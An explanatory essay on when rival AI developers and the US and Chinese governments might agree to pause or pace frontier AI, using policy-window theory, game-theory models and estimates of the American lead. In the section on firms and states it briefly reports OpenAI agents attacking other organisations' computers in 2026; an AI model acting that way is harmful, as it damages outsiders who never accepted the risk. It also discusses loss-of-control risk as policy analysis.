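# Windows of opportunity for a coordinated pause in the AI race

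## What is a window for pausing the AI race?

A window for pausing the AI race is a limited period when the companies and governments competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence could agree on restraint. After the window closes, agreement becomes much harder. The idea comes from political scientists, who use it to explain why a government can neglect a problem for decades and then legislate on it within a year or two. People disagree about whether the AI race has such windows and what would open or close one.

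### Who is racing, and on what

A few companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable AI models of their time. The American ones include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, whose best models have generally come out some months after the best American ones. Observers usually measure a lead, meaning how far one developer or country is ahead of the next, in months. The American and Chinese governments both treat AI as a source of economic and military strength, and since 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. The race is therefore two contests, one among companies for customers and one between countries, and a pause that resolved only the first would not stop the second.

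All of them need compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. A developer trains a model by running huge quantities of text and other data through it and adjusting billions of internal numbers, and every adjustment requires arithmetic. Models have improved fairly steadily as developers used more compute to train them, which is why a frontier training run can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Compute also limits how many copies of a finished model a company can run and how many experiments its researchers can try.

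Compute is an attractive target for anyone who wants to slow the race because it is physical, and so easier to control than ideas. The most advanced chips come from very few factories, and a large data centre draws as much power as a city. This advantage fades somewhat with time, because better methods let developers reach a given capability with less compute.

### Pause, moratorium, pacing and treaty

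A pause is a halt to training or deploying AI systems above some level, either for a set time or until some condition is met. The best-known proposal for one is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. It appeared on 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, and called on all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 31,000 people eventually signed it. They wanted developers and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which outside experts would then audit. They were not calling for an end to AI development in general.

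A moratorium is a pause that an authority imposes. The letter's signatories asked the labs to halt voluntarily, and asked for a government moratorium if the labs could not arrange a halt quickly.

Pacing means slowing the rate at which AI capabilities improve without stopping development. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, distinguishes pacing from stopping in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He describes pacing as giving companies adequate time to make their models safe, with outside evaluators to confirm it, while training continues.

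Unlike the other three, a treaty is a binding agreement between states. Its terms could require a pause or a speed limit, or only give states the right to inspect each other's data centres.

These differences affect what is feasible. Pacing burdens a company less than a halt does, so more companies might accept it, but it requires more judgment from inspectors. They could determine, at least in principle, whether a training run exceeded a set size, but they would have to decide what counts as "adequate time". A six-month pause has a different weakness, because everyone knows when the race will resume.

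### Kingdon's policy windows

The standard account of windows comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who studied how issues reach the top of the federal government's agenda in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He rejected the textbook sequence in which officials notice a problem, experts work out the options and politicians choose the best one. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains that he thought of these steps as three separate streams that can run in any order.

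The first stream is problems. Officials take only a few of the many possible problems seriously at any time. A focusing event, which is a sudden and visible harm or near miss, can raise a problem's priority, but Kingdon found that such events tend to hold attention only when they confirm an existing worry.

The second stream, policy, consists of worked-out solutions. These take far longer to produce than attention takes to shift, because specialists circulate a proposal, object to it and trim it for years before it becomes acceptable. Kingdon called this process softening. A proposal survives it if it looks technically feasible, fits the specialists' values, has a tolerable cost, and has a reasonable chance of being accepted by the public and elected politicians. Nobody can do all this during a crisis, so advocates prepare solutions in advance and wait for a problem to attach them to. Cairney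 and Zahariadis add that attention to a problem may rise and last only when policymakers know that a solution already exists.

The third stream is politics, meaning whether the people in power have a motive and an opportunity to act. A swing in the national mood or a change of government can give them a motive or an opportunity.

A policy window opens when the three streams meet. Often they have to be brought together by people Kingdon calls policy entrepreneurs, who may be legislators or leaders of interest groups. Most windows close before anyone uses them.

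American law on oil spills is a good illustration. On 16 March 1989 a congressman introduced an oil pollution bill in the House of Representatives. Eight days later the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled almost 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska, the largest American spill up to that time. According to the timeline in *30 Years Ago*, a history by the US oceans and atmosphere agency NOAA, the House passed the bill in November by 375 votes to 5, the Senate passed a different version ten days later, and the House did not accept the changes. The bill could easily have failed at that point. But oil kept spilling, with ten more incidents on NOAA's list before the signing, and in August 1990 the Oil Pollution Act became law after votes of 99 to 0 in the Senate and 360 to 0 in the House.

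In *Coastal Oil Pollution*, Kurtz (2004) looked at several decades of spills and concluded that crises helped bring about change, but only in combination with other factors, some of them slow-moving. The provisions of the law passed after the tanker spill had been stalled for decades in a few congressional subcommittees that were friendly to the industry. In Kingdon's terms, the spill supplied a problem for which a solution was already available.

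Kingdon took the image of a policy window from space flight. A mission that misses its launch window has to wait until the alignment is right again (Brunner 2008, quoted in the online note *Policy Windows*). People who miss a policy window also "must bide their time until the next opportunity comes along" (Kingdon, quoted in the textbook chapter *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*).

*The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) describes a critical juncture as a short period in which the usual constraints on political choice loosen and the decisions of powerful people close off the alternatives for a long time afterwards. Unlike Kingdon's window, which is a chance to act that may come again, a critical juncture settles which course is followed for a long time, though that may still be the existing one.

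A window for an AI pause shares features of both. Scares and elections will recur, so there may be many windows in Kingdon's sense. But the race continues between them. If one country's lead has grown by the next scare, or if the necessary chips have spread to many more owners, the parties may no longer want the deal or may be unable to enforce it.

### Three conditions

Kingdon's terms are loosely defined. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, counts 334 journal articles that applied his framework between 2014 and 2022 and reports a long-standing complaint that researchers share its terms without agreeing on what they mean. Without a stricter test, any month of alarming headlines could count as a window. Kingdon also first developed his model to describe a single national government. Congress could bind every tanker company in American waters with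 a single act, but no legislature has that authority over both American and Chinese AI developers.

For the AI race, then, a window is open when three things are true at once:

1. The parties that matter each prefer joint restraint to racing.
2. They can check each other's compliance well enough.
3. Someone has the authority to bind them.

The first condition compares everyone slowing down with everyone racing. A company can sincerely prefer that everyone slow down and still race, because slowing down alone may be the option it likes least. The parties that matter are those whose refusal would make the others withdraw. They almost certainly include the leading company in each country, but probably not a small developer far behind the frontier.

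The meaning of "well enough" in the second condition depends on how quickly a cheater could gain an advantage. The danger is breakout, which means leaving or cheating on an agreement fast enough to gain an advantage before the others can respond. Inspectors who find a secret training run after three months are good enough if the run would take a year to give the cheater an advantage, but not if it would take only a month.

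The third condition, authority, is easiest to meet within a single country. A chief executive can bind a company, and a government can bind all the companies on its territory. No higher authority can bind two governments, so each has to bind itself and believe that the other's promise will outlast its current leader.

Suppose two developers in the same country each want a six-month halt, provided the other halts too. They let the same auditors into their data centres, so each can learn promptly if the other cheats. The first two conditions hold. But their lawyers warn that competition law may treat the deal as collusion, and neither company signs. The third condition fails, and a government could fix that with a waiver. Now suppose one of the companies is in a rival country. Both governments can order their own developer to stop, so authority is no longer the obstacle, and both may want the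 halt. But neither will admit the other's auditors, so the second condition fails. The two cases look alike from outside because willing parties keep racing in both, but a waiver would not help in the second.

The 2023 letter mentioned every condition for a pause but did not meet them. It called for a pause that would include "all key actors", be "public and verifiable", and be imposed by governments if necessary. Yet it left developers and policymakers to build new regulatory authorities and systems for tracking large pools of computing power alongside the pause. Much of the means of verifying a halt, and some of the authority to enforce it, would therefore have arrived after the halt began. The labs did not stop. It is hard to know how much these gaps contributed, since it is far from clear that the leading companies wanted a joint halt in 2023. In Kingdon's terms, though, attention to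 the problem came before anyone had prepared the ground for a solution.

When a condition fails, someone may be able to change that. Leverage is the means one party has to change another's choice, and several groups might hold some in the AI race:

- chip suppliers, over every developer that needs compute;
- governments, over the companies on their territory, and over each other;
- staff, over the employers who would struggle to replace them;
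- investors, over companies that need capital;
- voters, over elected governments;
- rivals, over one another, through a credible promise to stop if the other stops or a threat to carry on if it does not.

### The calls to slow down

The 2023 letter was the first of several prominent calls, and the demands have changed more than once since. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence, which more than 134,000 people have signed. Instead of a six-month pause, it proposed prohibiting superintelligence, or AI that would far surpass human abilities, until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that such systems can be safe and controllable. In 2026 over 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a shorter text. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they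 asked the US government to help develop the tools for slowing down, but did not ask for a slowdown itself. In September 2026 Amodei, who thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, called for pacing. He did not commit Anthropic to slowing down alone. On its own, the company promised only to give outside evaluators ongoing access so that they could verify its safety commitments. Under his proposal, limits on the rate of progress would come from coordination among frontier companies in democratic countries, and a wider effort between democratic and authoritarian governments would need Washington and Beijing to agree. The first two calls came from a campaigning nonprofit and the later two from people who build frontier models, which at least suggests that the first condition is closer to holding inside the companies than it was in 2023. However, signing a statement takes little effort, and the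 employees who signed theirs disagree about whether deliberate pacing would do more good than harm.

### The sceptic's view

A sceptic could argue, with good reason, that nobody can identify a window until it has closed, and that the word merely labels the months before something happened to change. Cairney and Zahariadis themselves describe major policy change as difficult to predict, because it needs sustained attention, an acceptable solution and a spirit of compromise all at once. Capoccia's *Critical Junctures* recounts a British example. Demand for parliamentary reform existed among both the public and the elite from the middle of the eighteenth century, rising in periods of economic distress and falling in times of prosperity or national emergency, but the great Reform Act came only in 1832. An observer who had declared a window at each peak of demand would have been wrong for decades.

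Capoccia's remedy is for historians to establish who the key decision-makers were, which options they really had, and how close they came to choosing differently, rather than reasoning backwards from the outcome. They should also count near misses, in which change was possible but narrowly failed. This avoids circularity, but the method requires access to archives. The three conditions are a little easier to use, since anyone can ask about them before the outcome is known and can find that one is false. Compliance checks and legal authority are largely matters of public record, but governments and companies often have reason to hide what they privately prefer. A judgement made in advance that a window is open will therefore usually rest on a guess about the first condition.

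## Why do rivals who would rather slow down keep racing?

Even if that guess is right, and the leading developers and both governments would rather slow down together than race, they may still race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) gives the usual explanation, that they face a "classic prisoner's dilemma" in which everyone may be safer if all slow down, but anyone who slows down alone risks defeat. That description fits a stag hunt equally well, and a pause is much easier to keep in a stag hunt.

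### Two games

In the simplest game theory model of the race, two sides each decide whether to pause or to race, and the result for each depends on what both choose. An outcome is stable (a Nash equilibrium) if neither side would gain by changing only its own choice.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. If its rival pauses, it wins by racing, and if its rival races, it must race too to avoid losing. So both race, although both would have preferred a joint pause. Promises don't help, because each side would break its promise even if it were certain the other would keep its own. A joint pause therefore requires something that makes cheating worse for each side than complying.

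The stag hunt, also called the assurance game, takes its name from a story about two hunters. They can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Each wants to hunt the stag if the other will, and the rabbit if the other won't. For the AI race, this means pausing is the best reply to a pause and racing is the best reply to racing, so there are two stable outcomes. A side that is sure its rival will pause has no reason to cheat, but it is difficult to be sure.

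The two games differ in whether a side would cheat on a rival that it knew had stopped. It would in a prisoner's dilemma, but not in a stag hunt. Both games meet the first condition for a window, that each party prefers joint restraint to racing. The second condition, checking compliance, is more demanding in a prisoner's dilemma, because inspectors must catch cheats often enough to deter them. In a stag hunt, they only need to reassure each side about the other.

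### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Two equally capable rivals can each pause or race. If the race ends safely, the winner gains W = 100 and the loser loses 100. In a catastrophe, each loses C = 500. A joint pause is worth S = 40 to each, since both keep the benefits of existing AI and neither dominates the other. For simplicity, the chance of catastrophe is q whether one side races or both do. If both race, each is equally likely to win.

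Consider a side whose rival has paused. If it pauses too, it gets 40. If it races, it gets 100 with probability 1 − q and loses 500 with probability q, which averages 100 − 600q. Pausing is at least as good when 40 ≥ 100 − 600q, so when q is at least 10%. The general formula is

q ≥ (W − S) / (W + C).

The table gives one side's average payoff at a catastrophe risk below that threshold and at one above it.

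| This side's choice | Rival pauses, 5% risk | Rival races, 5% risk | Rival pauses, 15% risk | Rival races, 15% risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause | 40 | −120 | 40 | −160 |
| Race | 70 | −25 | 10 | −75 |

At a 5% risk of catastrophe, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, since racing is better whatever the rival does. At 15% it is a stag hunt. Racing against a paused rival now brings only 10, so neither side would break a pause it trusted the other to keep. But if the rival races, pausing brings −160 and racing brings −75, so racing is the better reply. These payoffs assume that a second racer adds no danger. Even if it did, racing would remain the better reply to racing unless a two-sided race carried a catastrophe risk above 32%.

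Two sides that both put the risk of catastrophe at 15% can be stuck in a race that each would rather leave. Pausing is the better choice for a side only if it thinks its rival is more than about 74% likely to pause too. If the risk is 25%, that threshold falls to about 45%. So a higher risk removes the temptation to cheat and also reduces the trust that a pause requires.

At 5%, trust isn't enough to sustain a pause, because a side that trusts its rival to pause still gains 30 by cheating. Detection can make the pause hold. Suppose the rival detects cheating with probability d, early enough that both sides then race on equal terms. The cheating side gets 70 if it goes undetected and −25 if it is caught, for an average of 70 − 95d. The pause holds when this average is no more than the 40 each side gets from pausing, so d must be at least about 32%. This threshold is fairly low because a two-sided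 race is so much worse than a pause.

A larger prize, by contrast, makes a pause harder to achieve. If winning is worth 200 instead of 100, the risk threshold rises from 10% to about 23%. Two sides that agree on a 15% risk are then back in a prisoner's dilemma, and would need to catch about 43% of cheats to hold a pause. If the prize is big enough, both sides prefer racing to a joint pause, so inspections can't help. Game theorists call this Deadlock. For example, at 5% risk and a prize of 300, racing together brings each side an average of 70, against 40 for pausing together.

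A change in beliefs about the risk, the size of the prize or the odds of detection can open or close a window even if the other two stay the same. An accident that convinces both sides that the risk is 15% rather than 5% would turn a pause that needs policing into one that needs only assurance. A breakthrough that convinces them that the winner will take everything could undo this within weeks. The two sides may also hold different beliefs. If one puts the risk at 15% and the other at 5%, the second would cheat on a pause, and the first will race if it realises this. How much policing the deal needs therefore depends on the beliefs of the less worried side.

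### Which game is the AI race?

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, uses the same set-up, except that a joint pause is worth zero, which makes the threshold W / (W + C). If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk is enough to make the race a stag hunt, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough.

The post is a reply to two people who think a deal is hopeless. One of them, Hunter Ash, argued that nuclear deterrence offers no model for AI, because a country can build a nuclear weapon without using it, whereas building a superintelligence is the same act as using it. A country that stopped could not retaliate against a rival that secretly carried on and succeeded. Ash concluded that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". But a threshold of 50% follows only if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good,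 which is implausible when doom means human extinction.

Ash's fear of losing still matters, because a higher cost of losing raises the trust each side needs in the other. In the worked example at 15% risk, doubling that cost to 200 raises the confidence needed from 74% to about 81%. But the cost of losing isn't in the threshold formula, so it gives a side no reason to cheat on a rival it trusts.

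The second opponent is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, whose 2024 argument seems to me harder to answer.

He expects governments to take the danger seriously only once they also see that falling a few months behind could be permanent (*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes him at length). In the example, this means that the prize, W, rises along with the perceived risk, q. If a scare raises the perceived risk from 5% to 15% but also doubles the prize, both sides are still in a prisoner's dilemma, and the detection rate they need rises from 32% to 43%.

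*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses the same reasoning to argue against racing. It accepts that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first, but argues that a race would therefore bring a heightened risk of war between great powers, as well as loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. It concludes that states face a trust dilemma, in which cooperation is the sound choice.

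*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American policy research organisation RAND, finds a similar dividing line. In its model, two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most economic and military work, gets A, and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both pay an expected cost c. Let x be a cautious country's chance of beating an accelerating one. Accelerating against a cautious rival then gains a country (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting c. If this gain exceeds c, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less than c, both a joint baseline and a joint acceleration are stable. The paper assumes it is certain that exactly one country will build AGI, so its cautious option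 is a slower race, not a halt.

Algebra can't settle which of these positions is right, because that depends on what particular people believe. The LessWrong post notes that Amodei and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, have both put the probability of AI catastrophe at 10% or more. President Trump, by contrast, has said "Whoever wins AI, wins" and called fear of AI a "hoax", according to a September 2026 opinion piece by Aditya Sinha in The New Indian Express. Taken literally, his remarks imply a very large W and a q near zero. Company heads could therefore be in a stag hunt with one another while their government is in a prisoner's dilemma, or a Deadlock, with China. However, public statements are poor evidence of private beliefs, and the post reaches no conclusion about a recent speech in which Xi Jinping mentioned loss of control.

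### How much safety racers give up

Rivals choose how carefully to race, as well as whether to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) focuses on how careful they are. Each team in its model has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and picks a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

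A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When all teams know each other's capabilities, a short argument gives the leader's safety level. Say that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a lead of Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake it, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then win, and its AI would work with probability of about s − Δ, so that is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win instead, it gets s(1 − e). Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as

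s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without inviting an attack, so it chooses s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead and e is the enmity between the rivals. This matches the paper's result. A leader with a lead of 0.2 and a bitter enemy (e = 1) chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. With the same lead, halving the enmity doubles the safety level to 0.4, and reducing it to 0.2 allows complete safety.

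More teams usually make matters worse, because the runner-up is likely to be closer behind. More information usually does too. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is at its maximum and capabilities range from 0 to 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No capabilities, even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
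| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

The units are arbitrary, so the comparisons matter more than the absolute figures. Teams have the strongest reason to cut corners when they know they are nearly tied, which they can't know without information about capabilities. However, extra teams reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race. Full information can also be safer than private information when enmity and the importance of capability are both low.

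The finding that information is dangerous assumes that the highest score wins for certain, however small the margin. Whether it holds more generally matters to anyone planning a pause, because inspection produces information. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the race. Learning a rival's capability then has two effects: states that find themselves far apart compete less, and states that find themselves close cut safety drastically. The second effect dominates only when a small advantage nearly settles the race. Otherwise, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge.

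Armstrong and colleagues' model also cannot represent a negotiated pause, because the teams choose only once and cannot punish a broken promise. In the model, a disaster is never worse than defeat by a hated rival, which excludes the worked example, where catastrophe is five times as bad as losing.

### Four regimes

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop that last restriction. Their preprint, which comes from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, asks when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. It has four parameters: the capability gap between two states, the winner's advantage (from 0 to 1), the cost of losing control of the AI, and uncertainty about whether anyone can build it. A state that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers, and a state that pauses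 accepts none. Depending on the parameters, the two states end up in one of four regimes:

- Safe Harmony, where each pauses whatever the other does.
- Trust, which is the stag hunt.
- Preemption, where both race. The prisoner's dilemma falls in this regime.
- Subversion, where the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

The appendix contains formulas for the boundaries. For two equal states in a winner-takes-all race with low uncertainty (0.1 on the preprint's scale), Preemption gives way to Trust once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, and Trust gives way to Safe Harmony at about 8.9 times. If uncertainty doubles to 0.2, these boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 2.2 because cutting corners improves a state's chance of winning by less. A state racing against a paused equal then wins about 68% of the time, down from 82%. Reducing the winner's advantage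 to 0.7 while keeping uncertainty low also lowers the first boundary to about 0.8.

These thresholds look encouraging for a pause, but they depend on the odd assumption that when both states "pause", one of them still wins the race safely. Two equally matched states therefore get an average of 0.5 each from a moratorium, even in a winner-takes-all race. That is much closer to careful pacing with a guaranteed safe outcome than to a halt. If a joint halt left both states with nothing, the first boundary would be about 5.7 instead of 1.6. A halt is probably worth more than nothing, so the right threshold for it may lie between these two values.

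Roussel and colleagues also argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI risks by 28 countries, and the creation of government AI safety institutes. This evidence shows that more people are worried, but not that their worry has grown faster than their estimate of the prize, and the boundaries depend on both. Sinha observes that remarks like Trump's put the winner's advantage at its maximum, where the room for agreement is smallest.

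### Agreements that enforce themselves

In all the models above except a second version of RAND's, each side chooses once. Real rivals can watch each other and respond, and the threat of a response can sustain a pause even in a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham and colleagues show this by repeating their game until AGI arrives. Both countries stay at the baseline pace, but if either accelerates, both accelerate permanently. Cooperation can last if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and both countries benefit more in the meantime from careful development than from a mutual race. As AGI seems closer, the countries expect fewer rounds in which to punish cheating, so the threat deters less. An agreement that relies only on the threat of retaliation could therefore be stable for years and collapse when AGI appears close.

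*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, studies a different bargain. In the paper's game, two states can do research in every period. Research sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes a failure that hurts both states. At some unknown point, a discovery turns out to be transformative AI, which ends the game. Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research, and each time the leader discovers something new, it gives the laggard one older piece of knowledge, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the bargain, they go back to racing.

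Why not simply pay the laggard to stop? In some cases that works. In others it runs into a commitment problem, meaning that a deal both sides would like fails because one of them will later have reason to break it. While the leader pays, its lead grows, until the laggard is too far behind to be a threat and the leader has no reason to go on paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it would quit before that point. The leader can foresee that in turn, and the deal unravels from the end backwards. Sharing knowledge avoids the problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race. (The size of the gap still matters, and some gaps allow no bargain.)

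Stafford and Trager also tested the bargain when one side can't fully observe the other. In one extension the leader can't observe the laggard's secret research unless it causes a failure, and in another the laggard can't observe the leader's discoveries. Agreements are still possible in both for some parameter values. For example, the laggard may have little to gain from cheating if transformative AI is probably a long way off, or if secret research is likely to go badly wrong.

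As a guide to pausing the AI race, this model has three weaknesses. First, the leader never pauses. With the United States ahead, Beijing would have to give up any chance of reaching transformative AI first while the United States carried on towards it. Second, sharing is the opposite of American policy on advanced chips. Third, the chance that the next discovery will be the decisive one never changes, so the finish never looks any nearer. The model can therefore explain why a bargain is possible at a given gap, but not how a window could close because both sides think the end is approaching.

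### Firms and states as players

Most of these models have two players, each acting as a single decision-maker. This fits two governments better than companies, because more than two companies are racing. A pause is worth less to the top two if a third can catch up while they wait. Companies also earn money from each new AI model, which gives them a reason to keep going apart from any final prize. But a company usually has less to lose in a commercial race than a country that fears military domination, and companies in the same country share a government that can punish whichever one breaks a pause.

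Companies may also count the harm differently. The models discussed so far assume that a catastrophe hurts everyone, including whoever caused it. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead assumes that unsafe developers move faster but risk a setback that destroys only their own gains. That fits a firm whose product fails and drives away its customers, but not an accident that harms outsiders. Sinha argues that when OpenAI agents attacked other organisations' computers in the summer of 2026, no customer's choice would have made the company pay for the risk, because the victims were not its customers.

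Governments and individual leaders also have interests that can differ from their country's. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American administration is also competing with its domestic opponents on a four-year cycle, which may reward a quick win over a safer long-term outcome. A commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that for an ageing person, building superintelligence quickly could be the difference between dying and living more or less forever. A leader who believed that would value winning far more than the country does.

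People who simulate the AI race in games find cooperation difficult too. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that the best chances of a good outcome came from recognising the scale of the problem early, building trust over years, and eventually reaching agreements with rigorous verification. Even when the players agreed to slow down and nobody managed to cheat, they typically still had to roll dice to decide how the game ended, because a pause gives researchers time to make AI safe but doesn't guarantee success. The worked example gave a joint pause a guaranteed payoff of 40, but real negotiators would have to guess that number too.

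## Does a large lead help or hinder a deal?

Real negotiators would also bargain from unequal positions, because American developers are ahead of Chinese ones. A lead makes it safer for the leader to slow down alone. It helps less with a joint deal, and can prevent one, because both sides care whether the lead will grow or shrink. A side that expects to gain on its rival would rather wait, and a side that expects to lose ground has a reason to act before that happens.

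### The commitment problem

The theory comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon argued that because war destroys lives and wealth, some peaceful settlement should always leave both sides better off than fighting. He then explained why rational leaders still fight. One reason is that each side knows its own strength and has reason to bluff about it. Another is the commitment problem, which is also why payments to a laggard fail in Stafford and Trager's model. A state that expects to be stronger later cannot commit to not using that strength, so its rival may prefer to fight now.

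Suppose two states, A and B, share something worth 100 a year for two years. They can fight over it once, in either year. The winner gets everything from that year on, and each side loses 10 by fighting. B has a 70% chance of winning this year but only a 20% chance next year. If B fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130. If B chooses peace, the most A can give it this year is all 100. Next year A only has to offer B what B could expect from fighting then, which is 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10. Peace is therefore worth at most 110 to B, which is less than 130, so B fights now.

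Both states would have preferred a deal. If A gave B 100 this year and 35 next year, B would get 135 instead of the 130 it can expect from a war this year, and A would get 65 instead of 50. But next year A will have no reason to give B 35 when 10 is enough, and B knows it. If B's chance of winning fell only to 50%, A would have to offer it 40 next year. Peace would then be worth up to 140 to B, so B would have no reason to fight.

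In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell found the same mechanism in several kinds of conflict that scholars had explained separately. In each, bargaining fails when power shifts so far and so fast that the rising side cannot compensate the other in advance.

An AI race can follow the same pattern without a war, since B can race harder, steal or sabotage instead of fighting. Suppose the United States is A, and its companies expect rapid gains from recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems. Washington could promise Beijing a generous share of the benefits if China stopped competing, but nothing would hold Washington to that promise once American AI was far ahead. Now suppose China is A, because it expects to catch up as its chip industry grows. Washington would fear that China would respect a pause only until it caught up.

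Unlike an ordinary peace settlement, a pause can stop the shift in power that causes the problem. If nobody trains more capable models, neither side can pull ahead through recursive self-improvement. However, a ban on large training runs would not stop companies from stockpiling chips, researchers from finding better methods or spies from stealing them. Negotiators would have to work out which side these activities favour, and either restrict them or compensate the other side.

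The size of the shift is also disputed. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that AGI would not let a country safely disarm or invade a rival with well-protected nuclear weapons, so it would give its owner only limited power to coerce the United States or China. If he is right, the loser of the AI race would still be secure against conquest and would have less reason to take a desperate gamble.

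### What a lead does to each side

Amodei wants democracies to have as large a lead as possible, because he thinks they can slow down only by the amount of their lead before Chinese projects pull ahead. His company, Anthropic, has argued that closing loopholes in export controls and stopping Chinese labs from copying American models could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's safety level rises in proportion to its lead, which lends Amodei's view some support.

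But leaders may not use a large lead to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian describes hearing several people in Washington say that the United States should get further ahead first and would then be more comfortable with pacing. None of them could say how far ahead would be enough. Qian thinks the anxiety has little to do with measured capabilities, because people keep pointing to other advantages China has. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity does not make up for a shortage of advanced chips. *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) opposes any slowdown and calls it self-sabotage, and someone who holds that view would see a bigger lead as a reason to finish the race.

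Two sides that are nearly level can pause on equal terms, and neither has to explain at home why it accepted second place. But a small breach would put the cheater in front. A side that is one month behind might close the gap with a month or so of undetected training, while a side that is a year behind would have to cheat for much longer. A large lead gives inspectors more time to catch a cheating laggard, but it doesn't protect the laggard, which would fall even further behind if the leader cheated.

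The country that is behind also has to accept the terms, and a freeze would lock in its disadvantage. Whether it would accept that depends on what it expects to happen without a deal. If Beijing expects to catch up in two years, it would give up that prospect by agreeing to a freeze. If it expects recursive self-improvement to put the United States out of reach, staying a few months behind might look like a good outcome, but Washington would then have less reason to offer it. Each side wants a pause most when the other has the most to gain from racing, unless both fear the technology more than they fear each other. Whether a lead is growing or shrinking therefore seems to matter more for a deal than how large it is.

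The laggard might also do something worse than refuse a deal. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) argues that an overwhelming American lead could make China think its chance to act is running out. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it believed American companies were close to AGI.

### How far ahead is the United States?

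Researchers estimate the gap between American and Chinese models from either test results or chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, Epoch takes the score of the best Chinese model so far and counts back to the last day on which the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to about the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months. It was never less than four months and peaked at 14 in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4.

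This method dates models by their public release, which probably understates the American lead. An article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out. Its author personally estimates that this adds two months to the lead.

Newer measurements disagree about the trend:

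- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind and reported that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* sets this against an independent index from the firm Artificial Analysis, on which the gap has held fairly steady.
- The UK's AI Security Institute found the gap narrowing to between four and seven months, from six to ten for most of 2025, as NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports. This estimate covers cyber tasks and compares only open-weight Chinese models, which anyone can download, with the closed American ones.
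- In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that tighter limits on chips and copying could widen the gap to nine months.

If neither government can tell which side time favours, both may be readier to bargain. Each may also just believe the estimate it prefers.

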